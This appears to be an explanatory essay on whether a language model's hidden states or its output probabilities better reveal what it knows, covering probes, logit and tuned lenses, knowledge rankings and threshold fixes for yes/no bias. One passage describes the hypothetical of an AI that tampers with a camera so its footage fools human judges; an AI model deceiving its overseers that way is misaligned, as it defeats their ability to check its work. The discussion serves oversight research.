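# Internal States or Outputs: Which Better Reveals What an AI Model Knows

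## From hidden state to chosen word: where a model can be read

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It turns the text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and then produces one word or piece of a word. Evaluators usually judge models by the words they produce. Researchers who also examine the numbers often find that a simple classifier can recover from them an answer that the model gets wrong or leaves out of its output. They disagree about whether this means that the model knows more than its answers show, and about whether evaluators have to look inside a model to find out. Both questions depend largely on where the answer is lost between the numbers and the word.

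### One question, step by step

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tests several small models on short logic questions. A question of this form might give the premises that all metals conduct electricity and that copper is a metal, then ask whether it follows that copper conducts electricity. The prompt ends, "Answer with exactly one word: YES or NO." Each question has one correct answer and each reply is a single word, so there is little doubt about what the model answered.

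The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some later models have more than 250,000. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The largest GPT-2 uses 1,600 numbers per vector, and Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, uses 4,096. A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one position in the text. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. By the later layers, the hidden state at the end of the prompt can therefore depend on both premises and the conclusion.

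After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a table that holds one set of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, its logit. For the copper question two logits matter, and the margin is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. If h is the final rescaled state and u is the difference between the weights for YES and the weights for NO, then

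m = u · h

which means that the margin is a single weighted sum of the numbers in the final state.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The ratio between the probability of YES and that of NO is then e to the power m, regardless of the other tokens' logits. A margin of 2 makes YES about seven times as likely as NO, and a margin of 6 about 400 times.

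In the last step, the model or the software around it selects a token, either by taking the most likely one or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities. If the software restricts the choice to YES and NO and takes the more likely one, the answer depends only on the sign of the margin. A model that can write freely may produce neither word, so Villuri and colleagues score the two procedures separately.

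The model adds the chosen token to the text and begins again for the next one. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of reasoning in chess models, describes the choice as a collapse because the final vector may have represented several plausible next steps, and everything beyond the chosen word is discarded. That is true of the final vector, but *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard models also keep a cache of vectors for earlier positions, which later positions draw on. An intermediate result can therefore affect later words without appearing in the text.

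### What an evaluator can see

The copper question passes through five points at which someone outside could take a reading.

| Signal | Access level | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Text only (black-box) | YES or NO |
| Repeated samples | Text only (black-box) | A count, such as 93 YES and 7 NO |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | Probabilities or logits for YES, NO and perhaps other tokens |
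| Final hidden state | White-box | The vector from which the model computes every logit |
| Earlier hidden states | White-box | One vector for each layer and each position |

Anyone who can download a model's weights has access to all five, but the developer of a closed model decides which ones outsiders can see. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, reports that many commercial interfaces, including those for Google Gemini and several OpenAI models, expose the 20 highest logits.

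A user who can see only the model's text can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. This works only if the software draws tokens at random, because always taking the most likely token gives the same answer every time. The method is also slow when the model is confident, since at a margin of 6 a NO appears about once in 400 tries.

Grey-box access varies in how much of the final hidden state it reveals. A complete list of 150,000 logits is computed from the 4,096 numbers in that state and generally determines them almost exactly. Two of those logits give only the margin between two tokens. An evaluation that reports "access to token probabilities" should therefore state how many probabilities it had.

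### Probes and lenses

A reader can't interpret a vector of 4,096 numbers without a tool. The most common tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from a hidden state. To build one for the logic task, a researcher collects hidden states from many questions, labels each as valid or invalid, and fits weights so that the weighted sum of a hidden state's numbers is high for valid conclusions and low for invalid ones. The researcher then tests the probe on questions it has not seen. Villuri and colleagues used 30 logical structures. They trained on 29, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested on every structure.

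Like the margin, a linear probe on the final state is a weighted sum of the numbers in that state. The model's own training set the margin's weights, whereas the experimenter fits the probe's weights to the right answers. A probe can also read earlier layers, for which the model has no YES and NO weights of its own.

Researchers usually grade a probe or a margin by its AUC ("area under the curve"). Medical statisticians use the same measure for diagnostic tests, and *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. For the logic task, it is the chance that a valid conclusion scores higher than an invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the cutoff between yes and no, so a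 score can have a perfect AUC while the answers based on it are right only half the time.

Lenses instead turn a hidden state from the middle of the model into provisional scores for words. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the first, the logit lens, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The model applies its unembedding matrix only after the last layer, but the matrix can be applied to the hidden state from any layer because they all have the same length. Applying it at layer 20 shows which word the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing. In GPT-2, this often produced sensible guesses that later layers refined.

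The lens shows, in nostalgebraist's words, "some of what is going on, not all of it", and the post includes a good example of what it misses. One test text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed the word rising to the top only in the last few layers. The model must have carried some trace of the word through the middle layers in a form that the lens did not turn into a high score.

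On other models the logit lens did worse. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in two of them, BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top guess in more than half the layers was often the token that had just gone in. The trouble is that layers can represent the same thing in different ways, and the unembedding matrix suits only the last of them. Their tuned lens adds a translator for each layer, a matrix R and an offset c that convert that layer's state into the form the last layer would use:

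logit lens: scores = W · norm(h)

tuned lens: scores = W · norm(R · h + c)

W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling. Belrose and colleagues trained R and c to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities, and the new lens predicted the next token better than the old one in every model they tried. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) later described another lens, which reuses parts of the model's later layers and matches the final output even more closely.

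For a yes-or-no question, a lens gives a provisional margin between the two answers at each layer. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked three models that accept images whether a picture contained a given object, and tracked the tuned-lens probability of "yes" across layers. The probability fluctuated considerably in the early and middle layers before settling, and it switched between favoring "yes" and "no" more often as the researchers added more noise to the picture.

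What a result means depends on the tool that produced it. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, without using the right answers, so it shows the prediction the model is moving toward. A probe is trained on the right answers and may pick up information in the hidden state that has no effect on the output.

### How much each signal can hold

A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, the information in a fair coin toss. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most log₂(150,000), or about 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits. For a somewhat smaller model, Zhu and colleagues compare about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 for a hidden state, and describe the difference as a bandwidth gap of roughly 2,700 to 1.

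These figures measure storage capacity, not knowledge. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the general formula for vectors: the number of vectors, times the number of useful coordinates in each, times log₂ of the number of values that can be reliably distinguished in each coordinate. The formula assumes that every combination of values can occur. A trained model need not produce most of them, and those it does produce may not represent anything of interest. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) derive a similar bound in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* and point out that hidden states may also encode noise and spurious correlations.

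Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much of the space a model can use. They froze Llama-3.1-8B, placed one adjustable vector in front of its input, and tuned that vector until the model could reproduce a chosen passage of up to 1,568 tokens from it. Because a language model can guess much of an ordinary passage unaided, they also calculated how much the vector contributed, which was about 4,900 bits for extracts from books. That is far more than 17 bits, and about 7% of 65,536 bits.

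The model could make only limited use of even those bits. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with a stricter method that guaranteed perfect reproduction, then gave several models ordinary test questions with the tuned vector placed in front. Scores on multiple-choice questions fell, although the original passage was still there in plain text, and performance collapsed almost completely when the models had to write out their answers. They conclude that the vector may work by steering the model towards one string of words, without encoding information that the model can use in other ways. The result does not carry over directly to the hidden states of a model at work, because these were specially tuned input vectors, but it does rule out reading a capacity figure as a measure of what a model knows.

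Capacity explains even less for a single yes-or-no question. Whether copper's conductivity follows from the premises is at most 1 bit of information, which a one-word answer can carry. So when the hidden state holds the right verdict but the answer is wrong, limited capacity does not explain the error.

### Why some loss is expected

A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what can happen between the state and the answer. Write V for whether the conclusion is valid, h for the final hidden state, m for the margin and A for the answer. The model computes m from h alone. It then picks A from m alone, if it must choose between YES and NO, perhaps with a random draw that has nothing to do with V. Under those conditions

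I(V; h) ≥ I(V; m) ≥ I(V; A)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No later step can hold more about the truth than an earlier one. The reason is simple. Anyone with a good way of guessing V from the margin could do equally well from the hidden state, by computing the margin first.

The inequality doesn't require any loss, since a step may drop only irrelevant detail, but both steps here drop a lot. The margin keeps one weighted sum out of thousands of possible ones, so two hidden states that differ without changing that sum have the same margin. The answer then keeps only the margin's sign. Only a well-trained model would preserve the verdict through both steps, so some loss is expected and a gap is not surprising in itself. Researchers disagree about how large the loss is, what causes it, and whether it should be called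 hidden knowledge.

The theorem's inequality concerns the best possible reader and may not hold for a particular probe. A linear probe has access only to usable information, which further processing can increase by putting a fact into a simpler form. The inequality holds from one layer to the next for the hidden states at all positions taken together. It can fail at a single position because attention brings in material from other positions, so the earliest layers are not necessarily the best place to look. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, compressed hidden states from a small Llama model into on-off codes and measured how varied the codes were. At a given position, deeper layers carried more information. In the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, probes did little better than guessing up to layer 4 of the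 smallest model and reached their plateau by layer 16.

### A worked example with four statements

Suppose a model judges four statements, two true and two false, and produces these margins.

| Statement | Truth | Margin (YES minus NO) | Likeliest answer | Expected NOs in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 6 | YES | 0.2 |
| 2 | True | 5 | YES | 0.7 |
| 3 | False | 3 | YES | 4.7 |
| 4 | False | 2 | YES | 11.9 |

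Every margin is above zero, so the model answers YES four times and is right twice. An evaluator who sees only those answers can't tell which statements are true. But in all four pairings of a true statement with a false one, the true statement has the higher margin, which gives an AUC of 1. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 4 would make every answer correct, and an evaluator who knew only that half the statements were true could find that cut-off by taking the median margin. Villuri and colleagues observed a less clear-cut version of this pattern in a model with 0.6 billion parameters that answered YES to all 1,200 of their questions.

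Token probabilities are enough in this case, without the hidden states. Repeated samples are also enough, but they take more computation. The last column assumes random draws between YES and NO, and a hundred draws per statement would usually pick out the two false ones.

If statements 2 and 3 exchange margins, the true statements have margins of 6 and 3 and the false ones 5 and 2. The model still answers YES to all four. The true statement now has the larger margin in only three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC falls to 0.75, and no cut-off sorts all four statements correctly. If the model has computed the correct verdicts, the evidence must be in the remaining logits or the hidden states, and finding it requires a probe.

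## The view that internal states show knowledge the answers leave out

Sometimes a probe on the hidden states separates true statements from false ones when no cut-off on the margin does. Many researchers conclude that in these cases the model knows something its answers leave out. Their main argument is that the probe could not have supplied the information itself. A linear probe is only a list of a few thousand weights, and one trained on questions about other vehicles holds no facts about who built a particular bus. If it still picks out the right manufacturer, that fact must have come from the model.

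The second, harder step in supporting this view is to show that nobody could have read the same fact from the model's outputs. The early work barely tried to show this, and the later studies are more convincing largely because they attempted it.

### Early versions of the idea

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem before most of the experiments were done. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, they imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the camera will show after each series of actions, then carries out the series whose predicted footage looks best to human judges. Some actions might tamper with the camera, so that the footage looks fine even after the diamond is gone. They argue that the system must somehow represent the tampering to predict that footage accurately, although the footage doesn't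 show it. They call this latent knowledge.

An obvious remedy is to add a second output, a "reporter", and train it to answer questions about cases simple enough for people to check. But two different reporters would pass that training: one that translates the model's internal representation of events into human terms, and one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers match whenever people judge correctly but differ when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the answer matters most. Christiano and colleagues left this as an open problem and ran no experiments on it.

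Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, looked for something similar in real models. They expected to find it because a model needs some record of whether a text is true to continue it well. For example, a correction is more likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" than it is to follow a true sentence. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, companies and chemical elements, and recorded the hidden states of two models as they processed each statement. They trained a small neural network to separate true from false statements on five topics, then tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing gives 50%. The same kind of classifier scored only 54% on vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, so the wording of the statements alone was a weak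 guide to whether they were true.

Judging truth from OPT's outputs instead, by prompting it with examples or comparing the probabilities of sentences, gave an accuracy of at most 56%. This was a weak baseline because OPT could barely answer direct true-or-false questions, and the study did not run the comparison on Llama 2. The classifier was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had written, reaching 64% at best. Using some of those sentences to choose a better cut-off raised this to 71%.

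Their explanation of how a model can write a falsehood that its own hidden states mark as false has held up better than their numbers. A model writes one token at a time and can't go back to change it. After "Pluto is the", it is likely to write "smallest", because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin "Pluto is the smallest". A true statement may also have many wordings that split the probability, so that a single false wording is more likely than any one of them. Random sampling may also pick a bad word. None of this requires an intention to deceive, despite the paper's title.

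### Choosing among thirty answers

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer freely in full sentences and found that a probe worked best at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They tested four models on ten datasets. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a probe at that position distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.83 on trivia questions, compared with 0.79 for the best score based on outputs. The size of the gap depended on the task. The figures were 0.95 and 0.89 on maths problems, and 0.93 and 0.65 on Winobias, a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to.

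A probe that detects errors may only be detecting that the model is unsure. Orgad and colleagues tested whether the hidden states could also identify the right answer by sampling 30 answers to each question and using the probe to select one. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. The probe selected Blaenavon.

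Across all the trivia questions, the probe's choice was right 71% of the time. The model's usual answer, which takes the most likely token at each step, was right 63% of the time, and the most frequent of the 30 answers was right 67% of the time. On maths problems, the probe's choice was right 70% of the time, compared with 55% for the usual answer and 57% for the most frequent one. The probe helped most on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. On trivia questions like the Welsh one, where the model repeated one wrong answer at least half the time but gave the right one at least once, the probe's choice was right 53% of the time, compared with 11% for the usual answer. Where a right and a wrong answer came up about equally often, the probe's choice was right 78% of the time, compared with 32% for the usual answer. But for the version of Mistral without instruction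 training, the probe's choices on trivia were no better than the usual answers.

A probe trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely beat the logits, unless both datasets required similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness rather than one universal signal. An evaluator would therefore need labelled answers and a new probe for each kind of task.

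### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, thought that results like these only hinted at hidden knowledge. Recognising that an answer is wrong doesn't amount to knowing the right one, and nobody had defined what a model would have to do to count as knowing a fact. Their definition rests on ranking. Take a question, list its correct answers and some plausible incorrect ones, and let a scoring method rate each answer. The degree of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs that the method puts in the right order:

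K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

This is close to an AUC calculated within a single question. K depends on the scoring method, so the same model can have a low K under one method and a high K under another. A model has perfect knowledge of a fact according to a scoring method if its K under that method is 1.

In one real example, Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, was asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

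| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

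Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. When answers are scored by the model's probability of generating them, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks last, so K is 3/8. P(True) is the probability that the model picks the "correct" option when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct. On that score, "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with the fourth, which adds nothing to K, while "Volvo" ranks above two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, so K is 1.

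It does so narrowly in places, with "Volvo" at 0.080 and "BMW Group" at 0.065. It also scores all six answers below 0.5, so as an ordinary yes-or-no classifier it would reject them all. K, like AUC, does not depend on a threshold, so a badly placed one cannot explain a difference in K, though it can explain other kinds of gap.

Hidden knowledge then has a precise meaning. An external scorer may use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, whereas an internal scorer may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

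average K of an internal scorer > highest average K of any external scorer + Δ

where Δ is a margin large enough to rule out chance differences. The two sides of the comparison carry different burdens. A single successful internal scorer is enough, but every external scorer has to fall short, and no study can try them all. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True). They also asked the models to rate answers in words or numbers, but dropped this because it worked poorly in early tests.

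### A thousand answers to each question

The study used instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model was given about 1,700 questions of four kinds, asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. A capital city would be easier to guess, since there are only about 200 to choose from.

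For each question, the researchers recorded the model's usual answer and sampled 1,000 more according to its probabilities. If the reference answer was missing, as it was for 64% of the questions, they added it by hand. A separate model, Qwen2.5-14B, marked each candidate answer right or wrong. The researchers checked 1,080 of these marks and estimated that over 99% were accurate, though this figure was easier to reach because most candidates were plainly wrong. Of the answers Qwen marked right, 91% to 100% were right, depending on the kind of question.

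How the probe was trained affects what its success means. The 2,000 training questions did not overlap with the test questions, and the model's usual answer to each was correct. The probe was trained on that answer paired with a wrong one from the same model. If the training set had mixed questions the model could answer with ones it couldn't, the probe might have learned to recognize familiar questions, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. Using the model's own mistakes also made it harder for the probe to succeed just by rejecting answers to which the model assigned a low probability.

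The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and question type, and every difference was statistically significant. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external scorer, equivalent to an increase from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

P(True) was the best external scorer every time, and it did especially well on Llama, which is why Llama's gap is small. So showing a model the answer and asking whether it is right can recover part of what it fails to produce on its own. The 40% gap is more informative because it remains even after the model is asked. However, it was measured against three particular scorers, and a better one could narrow it.

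### Answers that never appeared

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the right answer to the list, and on 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it. One such reference answer was "Volvo Buses", though the model had produced "Volvo" for that question. The figure falls to 7.2% if it includes only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

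Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the study's totals for the spouse questions imply an average of more than 200 different candidates per question, and a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. However, 9% of all questions is only about one in six of those that the model never got right, and the probe found no perfect knowledge for most of the rest. A mistaken label can make a perfect ranking imperfect or the reverse, so Gekhman and colleagues treat the average K as their main measure.

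They also tested whether the probe could improve the answers that users get, by letting it choose from the 1,000 samples.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy over three models |
|---|---|
| Usual answer (likeliest token at each step) | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest probability as a whole | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |
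| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe's accuracy of 23.7% is 2.5 percentage points higher than that of the usual answer, a relative gain of 12%. Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, gained the least, going from 22.7% to 23.7%. A high K means that the probe orders many pairs correctly, but it can't choose an answer that is missing from the samples. Adding the right answer to the list raises accuracy to 32.0%, though this gain isn't available in practice because someone must already know the right answer. The result means that drawing more samples, a common way to get better results from a model, has a limit that better selection cannot remove.

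### Two cases beyond stored facts

All of this concerns facts that a model learned in training. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) instead studied what kind of help a request calls for, which a model has to work out from the request itself. They sorted requests into eight classes using three yes-or-no questions: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world, as a booking does. For example, adding an 18% tip to a dinner bill and entering the total in an expense report needs no outside information, but it does need calculation and changes a record.

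The researchers used 1,600 labelled requests to train probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They tested the probes on 920 new requests. The models also classified those 920 requests in words, after reading the definitions and four worked examples. An answer counted as correct only if all three labels were right.

| Model | Probe | Model's own classification | Probe, misleading wording |
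|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 69.5% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 54.4% | 58.2% |

For Llama, the probe was right and the verbal answer wrong on 29.6% of requests, and the reverse happened on only 3.6%. But much of the probes' accuracy was available without looking inside the models, since simple classifiers given only the text of the requests scored between 83% and 86%. The hidden states added roughly 7 to 9 points over the best of these classifiers, far less than the 25 to 38 points that separate the probes from the verbal answers.

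The last column is better evidence. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that mentions a report called "Current Stock" and then asks for a number that the request itself supplies. The text-only classifiers fell to between 36% and 39%. The probes also dropped substantially, but only to about 60%, so they evidently relied on more than word patterns.

It is less clear whether the models failed to express this information or failed to apply the researchers' definitions. Llama scored 98% at saying whether a request changes something in the world, and its probe scored 99%. Llama struggled mostly with saying whether a request needs outside information, where it scored 79% and the probe 97%. That label depends partly on where the researchers drew the line, and the probe learned it from 1,600 examples, while the model had four.

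Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* by using a method that needs no training. In models that accept images, they studied the vectors (called values) that a model stores for each part of a picture and uses while it generates text. In one test, the model is given a picture and must choose which of two others shares its artistic style. The researchers averaged the stored vectors for each picture and chose the option whose average was more similar to that of the first picture.

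| Task | Guessing | Model's answer right | Stored vectors right | Vectors right, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art style | 50% | 53.8% | 81.1% | 33.3% |
| Visual similarity | 50% | 79.3% | 91.1% | 18.5% |
| Matching points between images | 25% | 36.0% | 41.0% | 7.5% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the last column, but the column before it, which follows from their figures, is the fairer comparison. With only two options, a coin toss would be right on half of the questions the model gets wrong, or 23% of all questions for art style. The gap on art style is still large, because the model did little better than guessing while its stored vectors were right four times out of five. On matching points the difference is small, and the researchers followed an earlier procedure that reports the best result from any part of the model, which somewhat inflates the vectors' score.

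They also found that some of the visual information makes the model's answers worse. Certain stored image vectors in the last ten layers hardly varied from one picture to another. When the researchers stopped the text from drawing on these vectors, the model's score on a test for imagined objects rose from 78.1 to 81.2. A model can evidently hold useful visual information and still answer badly because of how later layers use the picture.

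### What this means for benchmarks

Most benchmarks measure accuracy using one answer per question. Gekhman and colleagues object that this answer depends on the question's wording and the method of selecting tokens. Taking the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely complete answer, which is why choosing by total probability raised accuracy from 21.2% to 22.3%. A single right answer can also mislead, because the model may have guessed, or it may accept "NYC" as the location of the Empire State Building but rank "New York City" below a wrong answer.

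On their questions, the models would have scored about 21% on a standard benchmark. At least one sampled answer was right for 44% of the questions, and the probe would have picked the right answer for 32% if that answer had always been among the candidates. People who hold this view think the benchmark measures what a model tends to say, and they don't accept a low score as proof that the model doesn't know the answers. Gekhman and colleagues consider this a safety concern because knowledge that a model normally leaves out could surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information.

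These researchers claim less than some of their titles suggest. Gekhman and colleagues set out to show that hidden knowledge exists. They don't claim that their probe is the best possible way to read a model's internal states or that their 40% figure holds for all language models. They used one wording of each question and did not check whether a model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France. Orgad and colleagues offer their probe as a tool for diagnosing errors, not fixing them. On their project page, they write only that a case like the Welsh one "hints that the LLM knows the right answer". Choo and colleagues say that other prompts or further training might get the models to state the same labels in words, and that they did not test whether the models use the information when choosing a tool.

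These researchers also have not established why a model fails to give an answer it knows. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict likely text may lead it to favour a common answer over a true one. Gekhman and colleagues think that differences in training data, training methods or architecture probably explain why Gemma's gap is four times as large as Llama's, but they did not test these explanations.

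## The view that outputs show nearly all of it if read well

When a probe finds an answer that a model doesn't give, the answer may still be in the model's token probabilities, and the evaluator may have misread them or not checked them. This is a simpler explanation than hidden knowledge. People who hold this view agree that a model's chosen words can leave out something it has computed, but they think an evaluator can usually recover it from the outputs alone by moving a threshold, adding examples to the prompt or asking more questions.

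### A model that always says YES

The best evidence for this view is the logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues. They used 600 short proofs, combining 30 logical structures with 20 topics. Each proof came with its valid conclusion and an invalid one that differed by a single change in meaning, usually an added or removed negation. The model judged each of the 1,200 conclusions separately.

Qwen3-0.6B, a model from Alibaba with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all of them and so scored 50%. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions, which the researchers had generated by fixed rules. Changing the order of the two options in the prompt made no difference. Anyone who saw only these answers would conclude that the model could not do the task.

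Its margins were much more informative than its answers. Without a probe or any training, the margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe on the hidden states. The answers were useless because every margin was above zero, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. Invalid conclusions usually got lower margins than valid ones, but never low enough to produce a NO.

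The repair takes one number. Villuri and colleagues replaced the cut-off of zero for the margin m with a fitted one, τ:

answer YES if m > τ

They chose τ by leaving out one logical structure at a time, as they had for the probe. The best τ was about 2.93 each time, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. At a margin of 2.93, YES gets about 95% of the combined probability of YES and NO, so the new rule treats a 94% YES as a NO. That is reasonable because 94% is low for this model.

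The researchers also reached 81% without labelled answers, by setting the cut-off at the median margin. This requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid, which an evaluator outside a laboratory may not know. An older method avoids this requirement by replacing the question's content with a meaningless placeholder and measuring which answer the model favours. It reached only 55.9% here, because the estimate moved by two standard deviations from one placeholder to another.

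It is less certain that the model was doing logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. Much of the signal therefore reflects how plausible a conclusion sounds by itself. The premises mattered far more when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped. The probe then scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

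### Why four worked examples do much the same

People often get better answers from a model by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. With four examples, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the logic task rose to 81.4%. Moving the threshold had achieved almost exactly the same accuracy, so the examples may not have taught the model anything about logic.

Villuri and colleagues tested this by comparing the margins on the same 1,120 questions with and without the examples. If the examples had improved the model's reasoning, the margins should have ranked the conclusions better, but the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The average margin, however, fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero. About half the margins were now positive, and the model began to answer NO.

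The examples changed the ranking somewhat. The correlation between the two sets of ranks was 0.79, so many individual conclusions moved up or down. But these moves largely cancelled out, and the shift in the average accounts for nearly all the improvement. Letting the model reason in writing before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any threshold on the original margins could achieve.

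Prompt wording can shift the margins in the same way. The researchers tested five models from three families, varying the phrasing, answer words and order of options. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had a relevant meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Once the average was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was no better than guessing, even when the margins ranked the conclusions well.

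Part of this is true by definition, because a forced choice between two words depends only on the margin. The experiment also showed that rewording a prompt mostly changes the average margin and affects the ranking much less. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy varied between 87% and 92% across prompts, while the AUC of the margin stayed between 0.954 and 0.968.

For the same reason, a threshold fitted for one prompt may fail on another. When Villuri and colleagues applied the same τ to a new phrasing, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two phrasings had similar average margins, but 63% to 75% if the averages differed by two standard deviations. *RBCorr* (2026), which tests a similar correction on various reasoning tasks, also found that the probabilities depend heavily on the model, the dataset and the prompt format. The correction takes little compute, but an evaluator has to estimate it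 again for each new set-up.

### What happens in larger models

The probe's advantage over the margin nearly disappeared in larger models of the same family.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, model writes freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
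| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

At 8 billion parameters the advantage is 0.008, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is barely above zero. The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when it could write freely, but for a different reason: 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading its margin or forcing it to choose avoids that problem.

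These figures are the main support for the claim that outputs show nearly everything, but a small difference in AUC can correspond to a larger difference in errors. In the 0.6B model, the probe classified 89.8% of conclusions correctly and the repaired margin 81.0%, so an evaluator using the probe would make about half as many mistakes. In the 4B model, the probe gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 questions the model got wrong, although the probe's overall accuracy of 95.0% implies about 30 errors on questions the model got right.

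Many other models also lean towards one answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on questions about words such as "probably" and "might", with written reasoning turned off wherever possible. One question says that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asks whether it is true that he might be there. The paper measures the lean by subtracting a model's accuracy when the right answer is No from its accuracy when the right answer is Yes. Scores range from 1 for a model that always answers Yes to −1 for one that always answers No.

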